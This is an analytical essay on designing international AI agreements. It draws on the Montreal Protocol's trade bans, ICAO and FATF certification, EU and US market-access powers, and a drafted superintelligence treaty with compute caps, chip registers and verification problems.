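The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases used in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foams and for cleaning electronics. By early 1985 governments were deadlocked over how to control them. The United States and a few others had banned most CFC aerosols, while the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had capped its factories' production capacity. Each side wanted everyone to adopt the policy it already had, which would have cost it little.

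The convention that governments managed to agree on in Vienna that March contained almost no duties. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but it doesn't limit any chemical. The conference also passed a resolution, which turned out to matter more. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that the resolution authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. It also required a workshop beforehand on what affects the ozone layer and what controls would cost. European industry opposed the resolution, but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped pass it. Two months later, British scientists reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica.

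UNEP held the workshop in two parts. The first, in Rome in May 1986, did not go well. UNEP had sent out more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies, according to its *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986). Two American studies had used the same data and reached opposite conclusions about the cost of aerosol controls. The experts couldn't agree on how fast demand for CFCs would grow, so they settled on a range of 0 to 5 percent a year for atmospheric models. The chemical company DuPont thought substitutes would cost three to six times as much as CFCs, and a European industry association said eight to ten times.

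The second part, in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, was more productive, probably because the participants were not bargaining. Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who chaired it, told them they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. One paper applied the European capacity cap to the whole world and estimated that the ozone layer would still lose 7 percent by 2050 and 14 percent by 2075. Another compared production caps with limits on aerosols and foams, and found that neither would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The papers showed both sides that the policy each preferred was inadequate.

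In his closing remarks, reprinted in UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), Benedick listed points on which he sensed broad agreement, including that CFCs were harming the ozone layer and that nearly all countries thought the risk serious enough to justify controls. He said it was for policymakers to decide how much ozone loss was tolerable. Formal talks opened that December, and 24 states signed the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised members to halve their consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s.

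### What outsiders lost and poorer members gained

The original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave members one year from the protocol's entry into force to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties too. They also promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to give no new aid or loans for building CFC plants in those countries.

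For industrialised members, the original limit on exports to non-parties came from how the protocol counted consumption. The protocol restricts each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have consumed 80 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one, so every tonne it sold outside the treaty reduced what it could use at home.

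A state outside the treaty could escape the import bans by meeting the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it. This made the bans easier to defend as a measure against CFCs rather than against states that would not sign. The protocol also told members to consider extending the bans to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as the computer chips that experts had argued over at Leesburg. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*).

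The protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. No government therefore had to bear the costs of the limits, or of the trade ban, with only a few others.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Many still thought this was a bad bargain because richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 a coalition led by India refused to tighten the protocol unless the industrialised members paid the extra costs of switching. Those members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with an initial $240 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, thinks few developing countries would have joined without the money.

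The negotiators put off deciding what to do about members who broke the rules. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the talks, but some Europeans saw it as a tactic to clutter the agenda. The members adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992. Under the final version, another member, the secretariat or the struggling state itself can bring a case to a committee of ten members. The committee makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's annual assembly, decides whether to offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend a member's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade.

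Most of the early cases concerned missing data. The committee invited 16 states to explain why they had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. A threat to cut off Mauritania's money from the Fund produced results almost at once. Victor nonetheless thinks that setting the limits first weakened the procedure, because governments that feared missing them would then agree only to mild enforcement.

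### Russia misses its deadline

The Soviet Union joined the protocol in 1988, and Russia ratified the stricter 1990 version within a month of the Soviet collapse. The members later tightened the schedule, which then required Russia to stop producing and consuming the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1 January 1996. Russia had met its earlier limits mainly because its economy had shrunk. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly warned the other members that they might not comply.

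Russia asked for up to five more years, no new restrictions on its exports, and money. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from an obligation. The committee did not address these arguments in detail. It treated Russia's warning as a case that Russia had brought against itself, as UNEP's *Decision VII/18* records. No other government had to accuse Russia, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons happens only if another government requests it.

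The members dealt with the case in Vienna in December 1995. Some developing countries that competed with Russia for export markets wanted to shut it out of trade with the developing world. The compromise let Russia keep exporting to the industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided they did not resell the chemicals, and only implied that Russia could not export elsewhere. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, by established practice, a single objector could not block a consensus, and the decision passed. Werksman calls this rule "consensus minus one". Russia protested, but within months it reported new restrictions on exports to developing countries.

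The decision also recommended financial help. Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, to which it owed more than $54 million, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. The GEF paid in instalments and approved the second only after Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. The members recorded that Russia was in breach in 1996. They later agreed to treat it like a member in good standing as long as it kept to a timetable of its own, according to UNEP.

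Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 as well. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports that ten governments and the GEF funded a $26.2 million grant to close the last factories, most of it compensation for seven producers. The companies received their money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank planned to monitor the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Data for 2001 showed that the phase-out was complete (UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* thanks Russia for its efforts). That was five years after the deadline, the same length as the extension Russia had originally requested.

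Victor credits outside money and the threat of trade sanctions rather than the procedure itself. The money and the procedure are hard to separate, since the GEF relied on the committee's opinion when it released funds. The task had also become much smaller. Russian production fell from a peak of 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, according to the World Bank, and the economic collapse explains much of the drop. Russia was poor at the time and needed Western goodwill. Overruling the United States, another permanent member of the Security Council, would have been much harder.

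### Why joining can start to pay

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that the ban on trade with outsiders changed governments' incentives. Protecting the ozone layer benefits every country, including those that do nothing, so each would prefer that others pay for it. Under a trade ban, countries that stay out lose more trade as more countries join. Once enough countries have joined, joining is the better choice even for a selfish government.

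Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give Barrett's formulas, and a small example with invented numbers shows how they work. Suppose there are eleven identical countries. Joining the treaty costs a country 8, because it has to use more expensive chemicals, and its cuts give every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If there is a trade ban, each country also loses 1 for every country on the other side of the treaty's boundary. With *z* other countries already in, the payoffs are:

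- joining without a ban: 3(*z* + 1) − 8
- staying out without a ban: 3*z*
- joining with a ban: 3(*z* + 1) − 8 − (10 − *z*)
- staying out with a ban: 3*z* − *z*

| Others already in | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, ban | Stay out, ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 16 | 21 | 13 | 14 |
| 8 | 19 | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

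Without a ban, a country is always better off by 5 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everybody gets 0, although each would get 25 if all joined. With a ban, a country does better by joining once eight others have. A treaty with seven members would fall apart, because each member would do better outside it. A treaty with nine members would hold, and the remaining two countries would want to join.

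The ban makes the early members worse off, since they cut off trade with most of their partners. An entry-into-force threshold solves this. If the treaty binds nobody until nine countries have ratified it, a country can ratify first without risk. The ban is fairly credible once membership is nearly complete. When ten members shut out one country, that country loses 10 and each member loses only 1.

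But the trade ban does not guarantee success, because if no country has joined the treaty, none gains by joining alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a shared benefit creates at best a coordination game, in which countries want to do whatever enough of the others do. Barrett's model also leaves out retaliation, and real countries differ in size and in what they stand to lose. On climate change, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

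### How much the ban really did

Membership grew quickly, with more than a hundred countries ratifying the protocol within six years of the start of talks (Benedick 2005). But the import ban took effect only about a year before the Multilateral Fund began work, so one cannot tell from the growth in membership which of the two mattered more. India and China stayed out despite the ban and joined after the other members agreed to pay.

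Cheap substitutes are the main rival explanation. In the example, if switching cost a country less than 3, it would join without any ban. Some evidence fits this. In September 1986, a year before Montreal, a major industry lobby group in the United States said it would support limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont said it would call for limits on world production, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. DuPont (1986) still saw no immediate danger at the emission levels of the time, but accepted that emissions three to five times higher would cause significant damage.

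On the other hand, industry estimates given in Rome put the price of substitutes at three to ten times that of CFCs. The chairman of the technology session there noted that innovation tended to follow the price of CFCs. The treaty's limits raised that price and assured companies of a market for alternatives, which is partly why substitutes became cheaper.

It also helped that few companies made CFCs. The economist David Pearce pointed out at Leesburg that a few producers are easier to monitor than many users. Victor thinks voters' fear of skin cancer and pressure from campaigners mattered most in the richer democracies, and he notes that most of these countries phased out the chemicals faster than the protocol required.

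The ban probably mattered most for countries that imported CFCs and for companies that might otherwise have moved production abroad. It also gave members a reason to stay. Werksman notes that Russia could have withdrawn, but would have risked losing lucrative sales to developing countries. Barrett still thinks the design is worth copying. In January 2024 he and several co-authors called for narrow, binding climate agreements on the Montreal model, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

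### What carries over to AI

AI resembles CFCs most in its small number of producers. One Taiwanese company makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company supplies, and a few companies train the frontier models. A small group of governments could therefore keep advanced chips from outsiders. The United States began restricting their sale to China in 2022, but China cannot regain access by meeting a safety standard, whereas outsiders could regain trade under the ozone treaty by following its rules. An AI treaty would have to add that option for the restriction to encourage states to join.

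A trade ban would also work less well for chips than for CFCs, because a chip works for years after its sale, whereas refrigerators and factories needed a steady supply of CFCs. States that saw a ban coming would stockpile chips or build their own factories. The Leesburg participants likewise remarked that talk of a freeze on CFC capacity already gave countries a reason to build plants. Banning the trade in models would be harder still, because a model is a file. And if members couldn't ban goods made with CFCs, they would have little chance of banning goods designed with a forbidden model.

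A bigger difficulty is that frontier models have no ready substitute. People kept their refrigerators when the coolant changed, but a cap on AI capabilities would deprive them of whatever more capable models could do. In the example, a country that had to give up more than 13 would stay out even if all ten others had joined. Countries would give up much less under a rule that only required safety testing and secure storage of models, so a trade ban might be enough.

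Staying out may also become more valuable as other countries join. The last country training unrestricted models might gain a large economic or military lead, whereas the last country making CFCs would have had few customers. Suppose that in the example each country that joins also gives an outsider an advantage worth 1. With ten others in, staying out is worth 30 and joining 25, the same as if there were no ban. To bring in the last country, the members would have to withhold more than trade in chips, for example by also denying it access to their markets for other goods and services.

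## Aviation audits, money-laundering lists and access to AI markets

States that want to use market access as leverage can rarely examine every foreign company, so in aviation and finance they judge whether the other country's regulator is doing its job. When a regulator fails, every airline or bank it supervises suffers, even the well-run ones, which gives them all a reason to press their government for better oversight.

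### Auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the minimum safety standards for international flying. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its auditors check whether a government has the laws, resources and other capacities to apply the standards, and don't inspect airlines or airports. The audits, which are mandatory for every member, began in 1999 after members at a 1992 assembly worried that some states seemed unable to supervise their own airlines (*ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*). ICAO publishes the scores. If a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that the standards are met, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this doesn't necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

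ICAO can't ground a foreign airline, so most of the consequences of failing to meet its standards come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own assessments in 1992 (Cozen O'Connor, *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, 2022). They test whether a country is able to meet ICAO standards, not the quality of its individual airlines (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). Countries that pass are placed in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2.

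Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any. US airlines also can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers, because FAA guidelines allow this practice, called codesharing, only with airlines from Category 1 countries. The penalty is fairly narrow. FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) repeats an earlier statement that a rating doesn't affect a foreign airline's domestic routes or its flights to third countries.

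In 2015 Thailand met only 21 of the 100 criteria in an ICAO audit, with weaknesses in training and personnel licensing, and ICAO declared a significant safety concern, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. The FAA moved the country to Category 2 that December and did not restore it to Category 1 until April 2025. ICAO also audits strong regulators, and The Air Current reported that an ICAO audit of the FAA had found no significant safety concern.

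### A list without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not binding under international law. Even so, FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own legal systems) in its network.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, describes how a country ends up on FATF's lists. A small team of legal, police and financial experts visits the country, rates its laws against each recommendation, and uses eleven outcomes to rate how well the system works in practice. The evaluation often takes more than a year, and the country can dispute the findings. A country that does badly then has a year to fix its main problems.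 If it fails, it agrees an action plan with FATF and goes on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. A country that refuses to commit to a plan goes on the "black list".

Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the whole cycle, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports. FATF grey-listed it in October 2024, and the government strengthened bank supervision and prosecuted more money laundering. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and allowed an on-site check. At its October meeting, FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire, Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had named 22 places in June, so 18 remained.

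The lists work through national law and banks' caution. The EU and Britain use them when they draw up their own lists of high-risk countries, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). In the United States, grey-listing alone does not oblige banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). But many banks would rather drop a customer than pay for more checks. A bank therefore saves money by leaving a grey-listed country, whereas a state that punishes a treaty violator does so at its own expense.

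A Security Council veto does not protect a country from being listed by FATF. Russia, which has a veto, was on an earlier FATF list of "non-cooperative" countries from June 2000 to October 2002, according to Kida and Paetzold's table of listings.

### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold studied how much foreign money a country loses when FATF grey-lists it. Comparing inflows before and after a listing isn't enough, because a global crisis or a falling currency could reduce them at the same time. Their quarterly data cover 81 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which FATF had listed. They had 2,842 variables that might matter, including exchange rates, reserves, American interest rates and many combinations of such factors, which is far too many for an ordinary regression.

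They used a technique called lasso to choose among them. It looks for the coefficients β that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ(*y* − *x*′β)² + λ Σ|β|

where *y* is the capital inflow and *x* the list of variables. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second charges a price λ for every unit of coefficient, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. Kida and Paetzold ran it once to find what predicts inflows and again to find what predicts a listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on listing, controlling for every variable that either run had kept. The second run guards against missing a factor that is only weakly related to inflows but strongly related to being listed.

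They found that inflows fall by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP when a country goes on the list, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of the listing. In the global financial crisis, only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their data had a larger quarterly fall. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows all dropped by roughly similar amounts.

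This figure covers a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after. Inflows recover after the initial drop, so the loss isn't permanent, and narrower windows give smaller estimates. Listings make up only 0.7 percent of the observations, though the estimate stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 percent when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the data to give listings more weight. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, so some investors might have left even without the listing.

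In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) try to isolate the effect of the formal announcement. One method is to look for a sudden jump in flows at the date of publication, which slower changes in the economy shouldn't produce.

| Study and method | Fall in inflows, percent of quarterly GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Kida and Paetzold, one quarter either side | 4.8 |
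| Kida and Paetzold, three quarters either side (main estimate) | 7.6 |
| Kida and Paetzold, four quarters either side | 8.2 |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, average around the listing | 1.3–2.6 |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, jump at publication | 1.2–1.4 |

The lower estimates are probably the better guide to the effect of the list itself, because Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately leave out whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. But losses during the evaluation also matter to a government deciding whether to reform. Estimates from earlier studies, which both papers review, range from no consistent effect to a fall of 15 or 16 percent in the growth of bank inflows. Overall, grey-listing is fairly likely to hurt, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

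Lagarda and Verastegui also find that countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. They say their results do not show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled on these systems. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee the companies. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

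The standards could require each country to license the development of frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. A data centre would have to account for the chips it bought, refuse unlicensed projects and report customers who were training frontier models. The model threshold already looks low, because the EU's AI Act, adopted a year later, presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many.

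Under most treaties, a government has to make a fresh decision to punish each violator, and each government hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Punishment would then happen by default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. They admit that if one or two key markets left, the others might drop the requirement so that they could keep trading with them.

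Leaving company inspections to national regulators also protects secrets. An international inspector who knew a frontier company's training methods could leak them, and rival governments would have a strong incentive to place their own people on the staff. The drawback is that the organisation would be certifying the regulator of the country whose companies caused the most concern, relying largely on evidence from that regulator. ICAO's auditors face the same problem with aviation authorities, but it is less serious because governments gain little from unsafe airlines.

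Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, even as passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Neither trend is much evidence that enforcement works, because aircraft improved enormously before the ICAO audits started, and a country can pass a law against money laundering without using it.

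They wanted a global summit to start a process for agreeing the organisation's structure within six months, and noted that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month. More than three years after the proposal, no such organisation exists. Later proposals often call for examining models directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites the proposal, recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could halt their development.

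### Two governments that already use market access

The EU can already exclude a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

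Losing the market is a larger threat than a fine. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it in the EU, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion, while a year's exclusion would cost €10 billion in sales. With the 25 percent chance of detection and 5 percent chance of false accusation from the earlier deterrence model, the fine alone would deter only violations worth less than €300 million to the company. Unlike the FAA, the Commission acts against individual providers, so a company's treatment doesn't depend on how good its home regulator is.

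The United States has shown how fast a government can cut off foreigners' access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

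Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company said a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

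Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026), and he let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, all of them American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and address them. Bove (2026) confirmed on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

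*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, Mondaq, 2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

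The episode shows a limit to the argument that nobody can ban trade in models because a model is a file. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can cut off users within hours. Sorting users by nationality was too hard to do quickly, but sorting them by country should be easier, since companies know where most customers pay from. Some users would still get round the block. But the order did nothing to enforce a rule on other states, because it treated allies and rivals alike and no foreign government could regain access by improving its own regulation.

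### Four objections to certification

**States without a vote.** Around forty members make FATF's decisions, and the rest of its network has to accept them. The poorest countries do worst in its assessments. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows from listing is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Part of that loss persists after delisting, so a wrongly listed country would keep losing inflows after FATF had cleared it.

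ICAO shows that a system of this kind can include every state. FATF examines even its powerful members, and adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier companies seats on the AI organisation's board and guarantee influence to the most advanced states. The organisation could also inspect companies for governments that cannot afford a regulator, which would make joining cheaper. A vote matters less to a country that would always be outvoted, so a milder penalty may protect poor states better. Losing access to large shipments of chips would hardly affect a country that trains no frontier models, whereas losing access to AI services could hurt its hospitals and schools.

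Countries with strong markets can act alone. The FAA decides whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards, and the American order of June 2026 did not rest on any shared standard. Trager and colleagues think an international certificate would constrain such decisions. World trade rules allow restrictions that protect life or health if they aren't arbitrary or disguised protectionism, and give weight to international standards. But the rules also contain a broad exception for whatever a state considers necessary for its essential security, and a government would most likely give that as its reason.

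Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because exporters would keep their other conditions. China could therefore earn a certificate and still be unable to buy chips, whereas the ozone treaty offered outsiders a way to regain trade.

**Open weights.** Some developers, including several leading Chinese companies, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download and run the model without the developer, so a government has no provider to cut off. An import rule could still reach businesses by requiring companies that sell software in a certified market to show which model the software was built on. Trager and colleagues point to existing methods for tracing where a digital file came from. But a seller could disguise a model by training it further, and a criminal group would ignore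 the rule. Control works better before publication, when the developer needs a licence and a data centre operator willing to host the training run. Certification gives a government a reason to impose that licence, but weights can't be recalled once they are public.

**Military systems.** The AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exemptions across its sample, and notes that governments often do not publish their rules for such systems. Trager and colleagues deliberately leave out military AI. In 2023 they expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought civilian rules could be a testing ground for later military ones.

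Their reply is reasonable for private developers, because an army that buys a model from a licensed company gets one that has passed through the civilian system. Export limits on chips would also slow a military programme that depended on foreign suppliers. But exclusion works only on states that still have access to lose. Iran and North Korea were on FATF's black list when Kida and Paetzold wrote in 2021. Both were still there in October 2026, and FATF was asking its members to take countermeasures against them. A government that trained secret models on chips made at home would be in a stronger position than either, since it could be denied certification without losing anything its programme needed.

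## A drafted treaty against superintelligence: chip registers, inspections and force

Certification gives other countries little leverage over a government that trains secret models on chips made at home. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* tries to reach such governments by counting chips and, as a last resort, allowing its members to destroy them. The draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods. Its fifteen articles set out how governments could prevent this. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

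That November, four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the numbers but changes who is in charge. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

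### The agency and its limits

The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All its members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, and elect ten of the fifteen seats on an Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would hold the other seats but have no veto, so a majority could order an inspection in the United States or China.

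Scher and colleagues dropped this arrangement. Their council starts with only the United States and China, acts only when both agree, and lets either one veto the technical staff. They argue that no agreement can work without both countries, which is hard to dispute. But the council could never act against either country, so each would have to watch the other with its own intelligence services.

The draft limits training runs by how many FLOP they use. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. The draft bans "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP", where 1e24 means 10²⁴. Post-training is further training of an existing model, including any training of a model that predates the treaty. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, hand over the code, and stop if the agency sees worrying abilities. Runs below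 10²² FLOP need no permission.

In the book's draft, a developer may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and allow only techniques on an approved list.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium above a set level of computation. The newer draft's limit of 10²⁴ is low, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty could not take them back. Its limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

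The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Other measures exist, but a developer can at least estimate how many operations a training run will use before it begins.

### What a cap means in chips

The draft measures hardware in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second with numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the maximum, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, is a reasonable assumption. The time a run takes is then

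time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)

For 1,000 chips and 10²⁴ operations, that is 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers and the treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full. They also judge how easily governments could find a site of each size.

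| H100-class chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁴ at the faster rate | Can governments find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | 4 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours | Yes |

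The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected, although a single cabinet-sized server of Nvidia's newer chips is already over the threshold. Training a large model from scratch on 16 chips would be impractically slow. The threshold works less well for post-training, because 16 chips can perform 10²³ operations in about six months, or 73 days at the faster rate. A small group could secretly post-train an old open model up to the 10²³ limit on hardware it never had to declare.

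Sites with 100 to 1,000 chips are the most awkward. At the 2025 price, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which any government and many companies could afford. Such a site could be used to break the ban within a month. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone would find it.

### Registers, and checks on what a cluster has computed

Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above the limit and put it in a declared facility. They would also have to give the agency a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, plus serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until the agency certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them. Large data centres could stay where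 they are and remain privately owned.

New chips would enter the register at the factory. This is made easier because only two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that key firms in the supply chain register their plants with a central verifier. States outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or machines for making them, much as the ozone treaty cut outsiders off from CFCs. Members could keep buying chips, which Scher and colleagues see as a reason to join.

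A register shows how many chips a country has but not what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem of checking their use into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators described their declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work took place at known or hidden sites.

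The accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 chips needs only three days for a forbidden run, so an operator could hide one by misreporting a tenth of a month's computing. At a site with 100,000 chips, misreporting 1 percent would be enough. Accounts at plutonium reprocessing plants are also off by about 1 percent, which can be enough to hide the plutonium for a weapon.

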